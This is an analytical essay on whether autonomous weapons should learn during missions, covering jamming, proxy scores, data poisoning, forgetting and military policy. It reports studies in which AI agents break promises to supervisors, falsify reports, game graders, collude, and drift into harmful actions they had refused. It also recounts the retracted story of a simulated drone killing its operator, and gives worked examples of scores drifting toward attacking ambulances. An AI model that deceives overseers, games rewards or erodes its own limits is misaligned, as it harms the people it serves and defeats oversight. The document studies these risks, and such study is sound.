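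Research on learning jammers dates back to at least 2014, when *Jamming Bandits* proved that a jammer can learn the best strategy with no prior knowledge of the system it faces. The method comes from a problem in which a gambler must divide a limited number of plays between trying slot machines with unknown odds and using the best one found so far.

Suppose a jammer has ten techniques. Against a new radar, one works 80% of the time, the default in its library works 30% of the time, and the other eight never work. Using the default every time succeeds in about 300 of 1,000 attempts. A jammer that tries each technique ten times and then keeps the most successful one succeeds in about 731. But it fails in about 89 of the first 100 attempts, and an aircraft under missile attack will not get 100 attempts. This is why Haigh wants systems that combine learning with existing scientific knowledge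 and can adapt after a single observation.

Learning can also protect a radio or radar from jamming. In *Learning Self-Awareness Models for Physical Layer Security in Cognitive and AI-enabled Radios* (2022), a drone's radio detects that its command signal is not behaving as expected, then builds and stores a model of the jammer. When the same jammer returns, the radio identifies it, predicts its behaviour and removes the interference. *Learning an Opponent-aware Anti-jamming Strategy via Online Convex Optimization* (2026) presents a method for a radar to learn to avoid a jammer only by interacting with it. Both systems can measure their success because a signal either gets through or does not, whereas a drone that attacks the wrong lorry receives no such feedback.

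Practical systems are less advanced than the theory. AFCEA, a military communications association, has described two early programmes to counter unknown signals in real time. Both were funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, one for radars and one for other adaptive systems. In 2024 the US Air Force was still paying for basic work on the problem, through a $6.4 million contract to develop a reliable algorithm (SwRI, 2024).

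The American companies L3Harris and Shield AI demonstrated autonomous electronic warfare in a simulation in March 2026, according to Taylor's *Electronic warfare autonomy software demonstrated by L3Harris, Shield AI* (2026). They have since completed a live flight in which the software detected hostile signals and steered drones around them without human intervention, according to Soha's *L3Harris và Shield AI trình diễn hệ thống AI tự điều khiển*. This is an advance in autonomy, but a frozen model could do the same, and neither account mentions software that changed itself in flight.

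People have become much faster at reprogramming jammers. Angry Kitten is a jamming pod that the US military built to imitate enemy jammers in training and now plans to use in combat. Government programmers can update it in days, whereas they once waited months for a contractor. By March 2025, operators were sending it updates in real time during tests (DVIDS's *NAWCWD engineers turned a threat simulator into an offensive electronic attack weapon* (2026)).

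### Lost links, fast threats and opponents that adapt

A drone whose radio link fails cannot receive orders or updates. This is a strong reason to give drones more autonomy, and Ukraine has done so. Horowitz's *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* lists greater autonomy to avoid Russian jamming among the innovations that turned recent fighting in Ukraine's favour. Losing contact is a much weaker reason to let drones learn during a mission, because a drone that is cut off for 20 minutes can finish the flight with the model it had at launch, and the enemy is unlikely to invent a new disguise in that time.

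The same confusion affects arguments about speed. *Autonomous weapon systems* (2022), by the Dutch government advisory bodies AIV and CAVV, notes that an incoming hypersonic missile is too fast for human reactions, but an air defence system can respond in a split second. The system can do this because running a model is quick. Updating the model takes extra time and computing power, so a weapon that stopped to learn would react more slowly.

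Speed is a reason to learn during a mission only if the opponent also adapts during the fight. Suppose a radar can use ten channels and a jammer can block one at a time. A frozen program that picks a channel at random each time limits blocking to 10% of the time, however well the jammer learns. A learning radar can do better if the jammer is predictable. For example, if the jammer never blocks five of the channels, the radar can switch to those and avoid jamming altogether. But this makes the radar more predictable too, and a learning jammer can detect and exploit the pattern.

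### What the substitutes can deliver

The table compares in-mission learning with three substitutes. The last column shows what learning would add if an armed force were already making good use of all three.

| Claimed advantage | Frozen model, more varied training | Choice among approved settings | Between-mission retraining | What in-mission learning adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing through a new disguise | Partly, especially with several sensors | Little | Yes, in hours or days | Help before the update arrives, if the weapon can confirm the target |
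| Countering an unfamiliar signal | Can flag the signal as unknown | Yes, if an approved technique works | Yes, for the next flight | A new response within the same flight |
| Operating without a link on a short flight | Yes | Yes | Yes | Very little |
| Long missions without contact | For conditions that engineers foresaw | For conditions that engineers foresaw | Only after return | Adaptation to unforeseen changes |
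| Reacting at machine speed | Yes | Yes | Not relevant | Nothing |
| Facing an opponent that adapts | Limits losses | Often | If the opponent changes over days | Use of the opponent's habits in the same fight |
| Reducing civilian harm | Partly | Partly | Yes, with human checks | Possibly adjustment to local conditions |

More varied training has worked well against changes that engineers can imagine. They can add pictures of tanks under tyres, branches, nets and mud, including combinations not yet seen on a battlefield. But they can't cover everything, and a model trained to detect tanks under any pile of objects may begin to report tanks where there are only haystacks. A frozen model can also flag inputs that it doesn't recognise. The company DroneShield has designed a detector to pick up drone signals that are missing from its catalogue (Military Embedded Systems' *Radio-frequency counter-drone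 engine detects uncataloged emissions*). Recognising that a signal is new is often enough to avoid it, but not to jam it.

Choosing among approved settings can replace more learning than advocates of learning usually acknowledge. The jammer that tried ten techniques used a fixed rule to choose from a short list. If people have tested the rule and every technique, this counts as choosing among approved settings, even though engineers would call it machine learning. The approach stops working at Haigh's figure of 1,000 settings, because people cannot test every combination of that many, and the best response to a new radar might be one that nobody had thought to try.

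Retraining between missions has suited most operations in Ukraine, where flights are short and crews can load new software before the next one. People can also approve an update on the ground and send it to an aircraft in flight, as Vedula and colleagues recommend for mission data files, but this requires a working link and someone who can analyse the signal in time. They also note that armed forces can deal with a new threat without reprogramming, by sharing intelligence and coordinating an attack with other units. This takes a few dozen minutes, so learning during a mission must be faster to be worthwhile.

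Hua's humanitarian claim gains little from learning in flight. Developers would set the aim of minimising civilian harm before launch, and could train a model towards it with labelled examples of ambulances, refugees and surrendering soldiers. A drone might learn something useful about a particular town, such as the hour at which a school closes. But people could give it the same information as a restriction on when and where it may attack. (Whether the drone could learn such things reliably from what it sees on the battlefield is a separate problem.)

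### Where no substitute is adequate

An aircraft deep in defended airspace may meet a radar signal that is absent from its library and that none of its approved techniques can defeat. If it has lost contact and cannot leave in time, retraining after the mission will help only the next crew, however fast it is done. The argument for learning during the mission is sound in this case. But the aircraft needs to learn how to jam or evade the radar, and it can do that without learning to choose new targets, as long as its designers keep the two functions separate.

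Weapons are harder to update during long undersea missions. The Dutch advisory bodies point out that data cannot travel through water at high speed, and a vehicle that surfaces to use its radio may reveal its position. Suppose a navy sends an armed, uncrewed submarine on a three-month patrol to find enemy submarines by their sound, and the enemy fits new propellers in the second week. Without an update, the submarine could spend ten weeks searching for the sound of the old propellers.

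Even here a small update might get through. If an underwater sound link carried 1,000 bits a second, a full model of ten million parameters at 16 bits each would take about 44 hours to send, but Haigh's table of 5,120 weights would take 82 seconds. People ashore could approve a change and send it if the vehicle came within range of a relay and somebody had already recorded the new propeller. Neither is likely on a distant patrol under orders to stay silent.

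Such a vehicle would have good reason to learn the background noise of the sea, which shifts with the weather, the season and passing ships, and doing so need not change what it attacks. Learning the sound of the new propeller, however, could change what it attacks. Nobody can tell the vehicle whether an unfamiliar sound comes from an enemy submarine, a neutral one or a research vessel, and it has no second sensor that could identify the source at a distance. If it records the sound without learning it, the navy can retrain the model when the patrol ends, but by then the enemy submarine will have had ten weeks to pass.

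## How learning can take a weapon beyond its authorised objectives

Suppose an autonomous submarine learns during its patrol. It detects an unfamiliar vessel, classifies it as an enemy submarine, fires, and then picks up the noise of a hull breaking apart. Its software records a success and raises the score it gives to similar sounds. But a sinking research ship would make much the same noise. If the vessel was a research ship, the submarine is now more likely to fire on another one.

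In this example, the weapon works as designed, including its update rule, and its orders have not changed. But a weapon that learns from its own attacks uses the result of each one to adjust itself before the next. A frozen model repeats a given mistake at about the same rate, but in a weapon that keeps learning, the mistake can affect later decisions and become more frequent, until the weapon is attacking things its commander never approved.

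### Scores that stand in for the aim

A commander who sends a drone against air-defence radars wants friendly aircraft to pass safely and civilians to stay unharmed. In flight, the software has to work with a proxy for these aims, such as the number of radars that have stopped transmitting. The proxy usually follows the aims closely, but a radar also stops transmitting when its crew switches it off, or when a strike cuts power to the whole district, including the hospital. A drone that learned from this number alone might learn to attack power lines rather than radars.

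Researchers have produced similar effects in language-model agents. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, use "misevolution" to mean that an agent's efforts to improve itself lead to harmful behaviour, even without an attacker. In one experiment, they gave seven leading models records of past actions in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, with the feedback each action received. When the models then handled a new case, on average 71.8% of their responses repeated something that had earned good feedback but harmed the customer, the patient or the business. One medical agent reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. Without the records, the models gave no harmful responses. Telling the models to treat the records only as reference reduced the rate to 51.4%.

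Shao and colleagues wrote these records themselves, so the percentages measure how easily a misleading history can influence a model, not how often an agent would build up such a history in ordinary use.

The best-known story about a weapon trained to earn points describes events that never happened. According to The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator*, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told it at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023. In his account, a simulated drone earned points for destroying missile sites but needed an operator's permission to attack. When the operator refused, the drone killed the operator. When its trainers took away points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

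Hamilton later told the society that he had misspoken, that the story was a "thought experiment" from outside the military, and that the Air Force had never run such a simulation. An Air Force spokesperson also denied running one. The society added a correction to its website on 2 June 2023, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*.

The story is therefore not evidence of how any drone has behaved, though its reasoning about points is partly sound. A penalty does not rule out an action if the drone can gain more points by taking it. If destroying a missile site earns 10 points and killing the operator loses 50, a drone that expects the operator to veto strikes on six more sites would come out 10 points ahead by killing the operator. The War Zone asked why the designers would deduct points for attacking friendly forces when they could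 block such attacks completely. It also asked how a drone that needed permission to strike could have struck without it, unless it could rewrite its own parameters. Hamilton's drone learned this behaviour during training in a simulator, so if the story had been true, testers would have had a chance to discover the problem before any mission.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, provides better evidence that training on scores can go wrong. It concerns reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores a model's actions and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run, which had included no safety training, and trained two copies of each version on thousands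 of invented documents. One copy's documents claimed that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents claimed the reverse.

Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could complete a coding task only by breaking the promise. The late version broke it 87% of the time if the documents had said that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time if they had said that it rewarded honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. What the documents said about the grader therefore made a much bigger difference after more training. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, gave a similar result.

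This matters for testing because a model that follows its developers' aim and one that follows the grader behave alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended. Højmark and colleagues limit their conclusions to the kinds of task they tested. The o3 versions learned this behaviour during development, with far more training than a drone could complete during a flight. A model that only recognises vehicles has no representation of a grader, so the finding applies mainly to weapons that a language model or a similar planner might direct.

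### When nobody reports what was hit

Even a well-chosen score depends on good information about results, which is scarce in war. The easiest result to measure is whether something exploded. After a strike, the camera shows mostly smoke and does not show people inside buildings, and a munition that crashes into its target destroys its own camera.

The following example is invented. A drone keeps a score for each category of vehicle, as an estimate of how often attacks on that category succeed, and it attacks any category that scores above 0.5. Army lorries start at 0.9. Ambulances are protected, so they start at 0. From a distance, the drone's recognition model mistakes an ambulance for an army lorry, and the drone destroys it. A closer look at the wreck identifies it as an ambulance, and the software files the result in that category. Since the vehicle is destroyed, it records a success,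 which counts as 1. The score then moves 20% of the way towards the result r:

s(new) = s(old) + 0.2 × (r − s(old))

The drone makes the same mistake three more times.

| Mistaken attack | Calculation | New score for ambulances |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 + 0.2 × (1 − 0) | 0.20 |
| Second | 0.20 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.20) | 0.36 |
| Third | 0.36 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.36) | 0.488 |
| Fourth | 0.488 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.488) | 0.590 |

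The drone attacked the first four ambulances because it misclassified them as lorries. Even if it classifies the fifth correctly, it will attack, because ambulances now score above 0.5. From then on it attacks every ambulance it detects, and each attack is recorded as another success.

An occasional correct report does little to stop this. If somebody had reported the fourth attack as a failure, the score would have fallen from 0.488 to 0.390, but the next attack wrongly recorded as a success would have raised it to 0.512. Over time, the average score approaches the share of attacks the software records as successes, so the score stays reliably below the limit only if a clear majority of reports are correct.

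The usual safeguard against a drone learning to attack ambulances is a fixed exclusion, a rule outside the learning software that blocks any attack on an object recognised as an ambulance, whatever its score. This would save the fifth ambulance but not the first four, which the drone had classified as army lorries.

The exclusion can also become weaker without anyone changing it. Suppose the recognition model learns during the flight too, and treats each destroyed "lorry" as confirmation that it was right. The four errors then teach it to classify more ambulances as lorries, and the exclusion applies to fewer and fewer of them. To prevent this, the exclusion would have to rely on a recognition model that stays frozen, and even then it would only be as good as that model. (A runtime monitor has the same weakness if it relies on the same recognition.)

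There is still good reason to put the exclusion outside the learning software. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes language-model agents that began to carry out malicious requests they had explicitly refused, often starting with harmless-looking steps such as inspecting files. The refusals existed only as text, and the control software did not treat them as final, so the agents went on planning. A rule that ends the attack in code does not depend on what the planner does next.

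Records can also mislead when every entry is accurate, because they tend to leave out restraint. If a drone holds its fire near a school, nothing happens that would be stored as a success. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested the effect of one-sided experience. Agents built on seven language models stored lessons from harmless web tasks or simulated household tasks, while the models' parameters stayed fixed. The researchers then gave the agents harmful tasks.

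All seven models became less safe on all three tests. In one web test, for example, GPT-4o carried out 37% of the harmful requests before it had any stored experience and 50% afterwards. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's rate rose from 17% to 23%. To check whether longer instructions alone could explain the change, Zhao and colleagues replaced the stored lessons with neutral text of the same length, and GPT-4o's rate was 38%. When agents kept adding lessons as they worked, the rates rose early and never returned to their starting level. Storing examples of refusals helped, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks.

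Shao and colleagues found a larger effect in a coding agent that worked through three rounds of ordinary programming problems and kept notes on what had succeeded. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before the exercise, but 54.4% once it had the notes available. Telling it to treat the notes as reference material raised the refusal rate only to 66.9%.

### From language-model agents to weapons

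These experiments did not involve weapons, and their percentages do not apply to them. A refusal rate measures how often a model turns down a request, and a drone that recognises vehicles receives no requests. The experiments are most relevant to a system like the language-model agent described earlier, which directs several drones and writes instructions for itself, because it would use the same kind of model and memory as the agents in the tests.

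The same loop can occur in weapons that don't use language models. The ambulance example requires only a score, an update rule and a faulty record of results. A weapon also gets less feedback than the agents in these tests, because customers rate the service they receive, while the people a drone attacks do not report back. But engineers can give a weapon much less freedom than those agents have. Haigh's small table of weights for classifying radar signals can misclassify a signal, but it can't write itself a new instruction.

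The researchers also designed their tests to bring out failures, and they often used other language models to judge the results. Most of the models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The experiments are good evidence that ordinary learning methods can erode limits that developers trained into a model, but they give little indication of how often this would happen in a weapon.

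### Conditions unlike the training data

A recognition model can fail on anything unlike its training pictures, as with the tanks under tyres. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, call this brittleness and describe how it could affect weapons. In one of their scenarios, a targeting model trained in forests misidentifies vehicles in a desert. In another, developers train a weapon on many landscapes but test and tune it only in temperate parts of Europe. The tuning improves its performance there but worsens it elsewhere, including in some places covered by its training data.

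Frozen models can also be brittle, meaning that they fail in unfamiliar conditions. Learning during a mission is supposed to fix this, but whether it does depends on how accurate the training examples are. Suppose a self-training drone learns from objects it treats as confirmed radars. If 95% of those objects really are radars in a forest, one example in 20 is wrong. If only 60% are radars in a desert, two in five are wrong. The drone's examples would then be least accurate in the desert, where it most needed to learn.

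*Position* (2026) rejects the assumption that a fixed, well-tested system is safer. It argues that the world will change whatever developers do, so a fixed system must either degrade unsafely or rely on human intervention, which has its own risks. The world does change, but this argument is strongest for machines that must keep running, such as a robot that has to stay upright when a leg fails. A weapon can usually refrain from attacking. *Position* also mentions research in which agents learn during training to act cautiously when they observe something new. Developers could train a drone this way and then freeze its model, though it would miss some targets.

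Experience with easy tasks can mislead a system as much as strange surroundings can. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) gave language models maths problems that they could solve either directly or with a coding tool. The tool was more accurate on hard problems, but direct answers earned a higher reward on easy ones. The models worked through a few easy problems before facing hard ones. With no easy problems in its history, one model that had received extra training to use the tool solved 59.2% of the hard problems and used the tool on 57.3% of them. By the fifth round, it solved 45.2% and used the tool on 17.2%.

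The model had carried its habit of skipping the tool over from the easy problems to the hard ones, although the scoring did not encourage this. Using the tool took an extra 0.5 points off the score and a correct answer to a hard problem earned 5, so the tool was worth using whenever it raised the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points. In the same way, a drone that spent its first day attacking isolated vehicles in open country might learn to skip a second sensor check, and continue to skip it after reaching a town.

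### Loss of earlier learning

When a drone spends two days learning over a desert, each update fits its parameters more closely to desert pictures. The basic learning rule does not preserve the parameter values that helped the drone tell a bus from an army lorry in a town, so the drone can lose that ability. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It is hard to notice because the drone performs well on what it currently sees, even though it may no longer recognise something it has not seen for days, such as a red cross on a roof.

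A standard remedy, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty to the loss:

L(θ) = L(new task) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the value a parameter had after an earlier task, Fᵢ estimates how important that parameter was for the task, and λ sets how strongly the method resists change. The method holds important parameters near their old values and lets unimportant ones move freely. This protects old skills but makes new ones harder to learn.

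Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, tested how well such methods preserve safety rules. In one simulation, a robotic arm had to close a tap, push a button and shut a drawer, then repeat the sequence, without tipping over a coffee mug. The rule about the mug never changed. One established method for learning within safety limits succeeded at 85% of the tasks, but its safety violations jumped when the arm first moved from the tap to the button, and again when it later returned to the button.

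Coursey and colleagues then combined elastic weight consolidation with a penalty for tipping the mug. This avoided the jump and reduced the total safety cost, a measure of how far and how long the mug tilted, from about 68,800 to 25,000. But the arm succeeded at only 14% of its tasks. Part of the safety improvement may have come from the arm rarely reaching the button, which gave it fewer chances to knock over the mug.

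The combination worked better on a simulated running robot that lost and regained its legs and had to stay under a speed limit. It earned 78% as much reward as an ordinary learning method, with about 5% as many violations. Here too, though, a robot that runs badly can easily stay under the limit.

The changes in these simulations were sudden and drastic, and gradual ones would probably have been easier to handle. But the software received a signal when each task changed, which a drone crossing from desert into a town would not get. The researchers also penalised violations but did not forbid them, so the tests did not address rules that a system must never break. The results varied greatly between runs and tasks. For the method with 85% success, the standard deviation of the safety cost was larger than the average.

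Shao and colleagues observed forgetting in a computer-use agent that trained itself on increasingly difficult tasks. The agent had refused harmful instructions and avoided fraudulent websites, but after training itself it carried out the instructions and clicked on the sites. In another family of models, safety declined gradually over 200 steps of self-training. Additional safety training repaired only a little of the damage in one of those models, raising its rate of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%.

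### An enemy who supplies the data

An enemy can also teach a weapon bad lessons deliberately, by manipulating the data it learns from, which is called data poisoning. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) considers an attacker who can influence only the data more realistic than one who can change the model directly. It adds that the danger is particularly great for systems that learn through a sequence of interactions with their surroundings. A drone that learns while flying over enemy territory is one such system, and the enemy controls what much of that territory looks like.

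The enemy can also exploit the scoring rule from the ambulance example. Suppose air-defence radars start with a score of 0.9, and the enemy sets out cheap decoys. Each time the drone attacks a decoy, the real radar goes on transmitting, and the software records a failure, which counts as 0. Three decoys lower the score to 0.72, then 0.576, then 0.461, and the drone stops attacking radars. It then gets no new results for radars, so the score stays at 0.461. A drone with fixed scores would also have wasted three munitions on the decoys, but it would still have attacked the next radar.

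*Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) tested how much damage an attacker can do with very little access. An image model learned ten types of object in five stages, two types at a time. The attacker could alter the pictures in only one stage and knew nothing about the model or the other stages. The attacker left the labels correct and only applied an ordinary effect, such as blur, to all the pictures of one of the two types.

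With one learning method, the model's final accuracy fell from 62.3% to 43.8% on objects from earlier stages and from 63.9% to 50.2% on objects from later stages. The same alteration had almost no effect on the other objects when the researchers trained a model on all the pictures together. This favours retraining between missions, when engineers can mix new data with old. Pawlak and colleagues also note that poisoning has no effect if the weights stay fixed. An enemy can still fool such a model with camouflage, but must camouflage each vehicle.

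In a larger version of the test, the attack worked much less well when the attacker altered 80% of the pictures of the chosen types instead of all of them. This weakness would protect a model that collects pictures from many independent sources, but it gives less protection on a battlefield, where an enemy can paint every one of its own lorries.

Pawlak and colleagues also proposed a defence that saves the model before each stage, measures how much the stage changes it, and restores the saved version if the change looks suspicious. The detector caught 80% of the poisoned stages in the simpler attack and 60% in the attack with selected types. Its overall accuracy was 92.3% and 86.2% respectively, but a detector that never raised an alarm would have been right 92% of the time, because 92% of the stages in the test were clean.

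Other defences have done well in narrower settings. *Online AutoML* (2026) tested adversarial training, which prepares a model with examples of manipulated data, on five methods that learn continuously from data on networks of connected devices. The attacks reversed labels or added noise. At the highest rate of poisoning, the best methods achieved F1 scores of 0.904 and 0.933. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real cases the model finds, and its maximum is 1.) However, both kinds of attack were known in advance, and an enemy has good reason to use a different kind.

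### Identical weapons with different histories

Two drones with the same software can behave differently a day later because they have seen different things, and a single incident can be enough to cause the difference. Shao and colleagues ran a simulated customer-service agent for 100 rounds and tested it every ten. Its behaviour remained stable until round 60, when its safety collapsed. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as the way to earn good ratings. A copy of the agent that had never met that customer might not have changed.

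The ambulance example has the same kind of threshold. A drone leaves recognised ambulances alone after three errors, when its score is 0.488, but attacks them after a fourth error raises the score to 0.590. If a fleet of 100 drones makes an average of two such errors each, spread at random, about 14 drones will have made four or more. An inspector who examined a typical drone would find a score of 0.36 and no sign of a problem.

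Sharing what the drones learn would keep them alike, but it would also spread mistakes. Han and colleagues simulated eight agents that each chose whether to collude against the rules and were rewarded for it only if enough of them colluded. All the agents saw one another's choices and results. When two or four colluders were enough, early successes encouraged other agents to join, and collusion increased from round to round. Early failures made agents less likely to collude when six or eight were needed. Training against collusion reduced it at first, from 76.8% to 35.7% in the best case where four colluders were needed, but the rate then rose again.

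These agents were language models playing a three-round game, so the figures are weak evidence about drones. But the problem of shared records does not depend on those figures. If the 100 drones kept a common score for ambulances, the fleet's fourth error, whichever drone made it, would put all of them above the limit.

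## Why armed forces may decline the capability

A commander who took over those 100 drones could not tell from the test report which vehicles they would attack. This endangers civilians, but it also causes trouble for the commander, who has troops in the same area and a plan that depends on the drones. Some lawyers and defence officials conclude that a competent force would not want such a weapon. The argument has four premises:

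1. Commanders need to foresee, within limits, what a weapon will do.
2. In-mission learning weakens that foresight.
3. Armed forces can get most of the benefits of in-mission learning in other ways.
4. A force that observes IHL must also keep proving that the weapon complies with the law as it changes, which is costly.

If all four are true, such a force has reason to decline the capability. Put as a comparison, in-mission learning is worth having only if

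b > d + v

Here b is the benefit that learning adds once a force has made good use of the alternatives, d is the harm learning does to the force's own operations, and v is the burden of proving continued compliance. Nobody can put reliable figures on these, but it helps to separate them because a force that ignores the law avoids v and still suffers d.

### The evidence for each premise

Nobody can foresee every attack by an autonomous weapon, and commanders do not need to. *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024), a set of rules for military AI from the UK Ministry of Defence, does not require a reliable system to be entirely predictable, but its behaviour must achieve the intended outcomes within acceptable limits. For a drone, this means commanders must know what kinds of object it may attack, how often it makes mistakes, and in which conditions that error rate holds.

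The French Defense Ethics Committee wrote that confidence in a system depends partly on the assurance that "it only does what it is designed to do". The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires the operator's interface to give transparent feedback on the system's status, according to Scharre (2023), of the think tank CNAS. A screen can easily show fuel and remaining munitions, but it is much less clear what it could usefully show about several thousand parameters that have changed during the mission.

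Armed forces sometimes use less autonomy than their weapons allow. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. It can carry out a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to attack. This is a manufacturer's account and concerns who selects the target, so it is only indirect evidence that armed forces may decline self-learning weapons. Russia seems to accept less human control. In February 2025 it deployed the V2U drone, which can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator.

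Learning can go wrong, as with the rising score for ambulances, which is one reason to think that it makes a weapon's behaviour harder to foresee. Another is the difficulty of testing a weapon that keeps changing. In a guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems, the US Department of Defense (2025) warned that when a system's configuration changes rapidly, it is harder to generalise from particular tests. In ordinary development, people at least know that they have made a change, whereas a weapon that changes itself adds versions that no tester has seen.

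Suppose testers show a frozen model 3,000 civilian vehicles and it wrongly attacks none of them. By a standard statistical rule, they can be about 95% confident that its true error rate in those conditions is below 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If the drone then updates its model every hour for three days, it will have used 72 further versions. Testing each of them to the same standard would take 216,000 more trials, all during the flight. The original tests still provide some evidence after one small update, because most of the drone's behaviour will probably stay the same. But nobody can say how much evidence they provide without some limit on how far the updates can change the model.

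Other methods provide most of the benefits of reprogramming during a mission on short flights, but not for an isolated aircraft facing an unknown radar or a submarine on a long patrol.

Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano argue in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) that states must apply more diligence to AI systems that can learn, because the results of the learning may be unpredictable. The UK Ministry of Defence requires tests of both old and new behaviour whenever developers update an AI system, partly to check that the system has not forgotten earlier skills. Engineers can run these tests in a hangar between missions, but not on board a drone that reprogrammes itself in flight. The principle of extra diligence is well supported, but the cost of complying with it is unknown because no such weapon is publicly known to be in service.

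### What it would cost the force itself

Because of the same lack of experience, the operational drawbacks have to be inferred from how armed forces work. The examples below are invented.

The most serious drawback is the danger to friendly troops. Suppose an army sends recovery lorries with folding cranes through a valley where a drone is hunting radars. The planners consider the route safe because the approved version of the drone ignored such vehicles in tests. During the flight, however, the drone has learned that a raised mast on a lorry usually means a radar, and a crane looks like a mast from above. The drone may therefore attack the recovery crew, who have followed their orders and whom nobody had reason to warn. A transponder that identifies friendly vehicles would protect the crew, provided it works and the learning software cannot change the rule against attacking vehicles identified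 as friendly.

Learning can also spoil a plan by making a weapon better at its own task. Suppose drones have to destroy a radar as soon as it starts transmitting at 05:40, so that helicopters can cross the valley at 05:45. One drone has learned that it hits more radars if it waits until they have transmitted for ten minutes. It attacks at 05:50 and records a success, but the helicopters have already flown past a working radar. The French Defense Ethics Committee feared a loss of coordination between human and computed actions if people no longer fully understood what a system was doing. The committee was discussing autonomy in general, but the problem is considerably worse when a weapon changes its behaviour during the operation.

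Self-learning weapons also make training harder. The French committee warned that learning systems could open a gap between what a weapon can do, how the chain of command intends to use it, and what the troops have trained for. Under British rules, training should teach users when to trust a system and when to doubt it. An operator who spent a month learning one version would have to apply those lessons to a weapon that now behaves somewhat differently.

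After a week of learning separately, a squadron's 40 drones run 40 different models. If one drone attacks the wrong object, engineers have to examine all 40, and if they also want to know how the drones work in pairs, they have 780 pairs to consider. If the models were frozen, engineers could study any one drone and correct them all. The UK Ministry of Defence requires its staff to withdraw an AI system that behaves outside acceptable limits until the right level of command has reviewed it, so a single incident could ground the learning squadron for some time.

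An air force could avoid most of this by resetting every drone to the approved version after landing. It would then lose what the drones had learned, unless engineers used the recorded data to train a new version. In that case, the force would still be retraining between missions, and it would also have taken the risk of letting the drones learn in flight.

Accidents would be harder to investigate. The French committee listed the questions that investigators would face if a Phalanx gun destroyed a non-hostile aircraft: who decided to use the gun there, whether they knew about the possible error, whether the deployment followed doctrine, and whether the designers had documented the risk. With a learning weapon, all the answers might be satisfactory and the cause might still be an update the weapon made during the mission. Investigators would therefore need the exact version that fired. Saving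 every version would be easy, since a model of ten million parameters at 16 bits each takes 20 megabytes, and 1,000 versions would fit on a cheap memory card. But a munition that explodes on its target also destroys the card, and a drone without a radio link cannot send a copy home.

Allies may also hesitate. Before British forces use AI from another country, a senior officer responsible for AI must be satisfied that it meets British policy, and the ministry expects a statement of ethical assurance. A statement written when the ally hands over a weapon can hardly describe that weapon after three days of learning. The rule does not cover an ally's own drones flying over British troops, although a British commander would presumably want similar assurance about those. The French committee also saw a danger in falling behind, and counted the ability to operate alongside allies among the reasons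 to keep developing partially autonomous weapons. Coalition warfare is therefore a reason to avoid unpredictable weapons, but not all autonomous ones.

### Policies and predictions

Writers often confuse two kinds of statement that armed forces have no interest in self-learning weapons. Some are policies, in which a government announces what it will or will not do, and others are predictions about what any sensible force would want.

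The best-known prediction about learning weapons is Vestner and Rossi's claim that no commander would entrust critical functions to a system operating outside the commander's control. It appears in their 2021 article *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*, which has the same title as a later Lieber Institute piece. They use the claim to argue for checking learning systems continuously while they operate, which they think would let people accept some unpredictability and still keep control. The claim therefore supports refusing uncontrolled learning, but leaves room for commanders to accept learning that they can monitor.

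Jeangène Vilmer writes that no one wants a fully autonomous weapon, because a weapon that set its own rules would be unpredictable and therefore "militarily useless". This is plausible for a weapon that might abandon its mission, but it is an exaggeration for one that stays on its mission and gradually changes how it recognises targets. Until it went wrong, a commander might find such a weapon quite useful.

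France has come closer than any other government to refusing in-mission learning itself, because it defines a fully autonomous weapon by its ability to change its own rules. President Emmanuel Macron said in 2018 that he was "categorically opposed" to such weapons because they would remove accountability, and the defence minister, Florence Parly, repeated the refusal in 2021. The French Defense Ethics Committee supported it on the grounds that these weapons would break the chain of command and conflict with the constitutional principle that the country's leaders must be free to direct the armed forces. It also feared an "identity crisis" among soldiers and a loss of public support. The concern about the chain of command applies most directly to learning, because if a weapon replaces its commander's instructions with its own, orders no longer determine what it does, even if every officer has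 obeyed. But the refusal does not rule out some learning within the framework set for a mission.

The UK Ministry of Defence treats in-mission learning as something to manage, although British policy may sound stricter. In the House of Lords' *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024), a minister said that the United Kingdom had no fully autonomous weapons and "no intention of developing them". Seven months later, the ministry's rules for AI provided for systems that change in use through online learning, and required planners to set out how they would control such changes and maintain confidence in the system.

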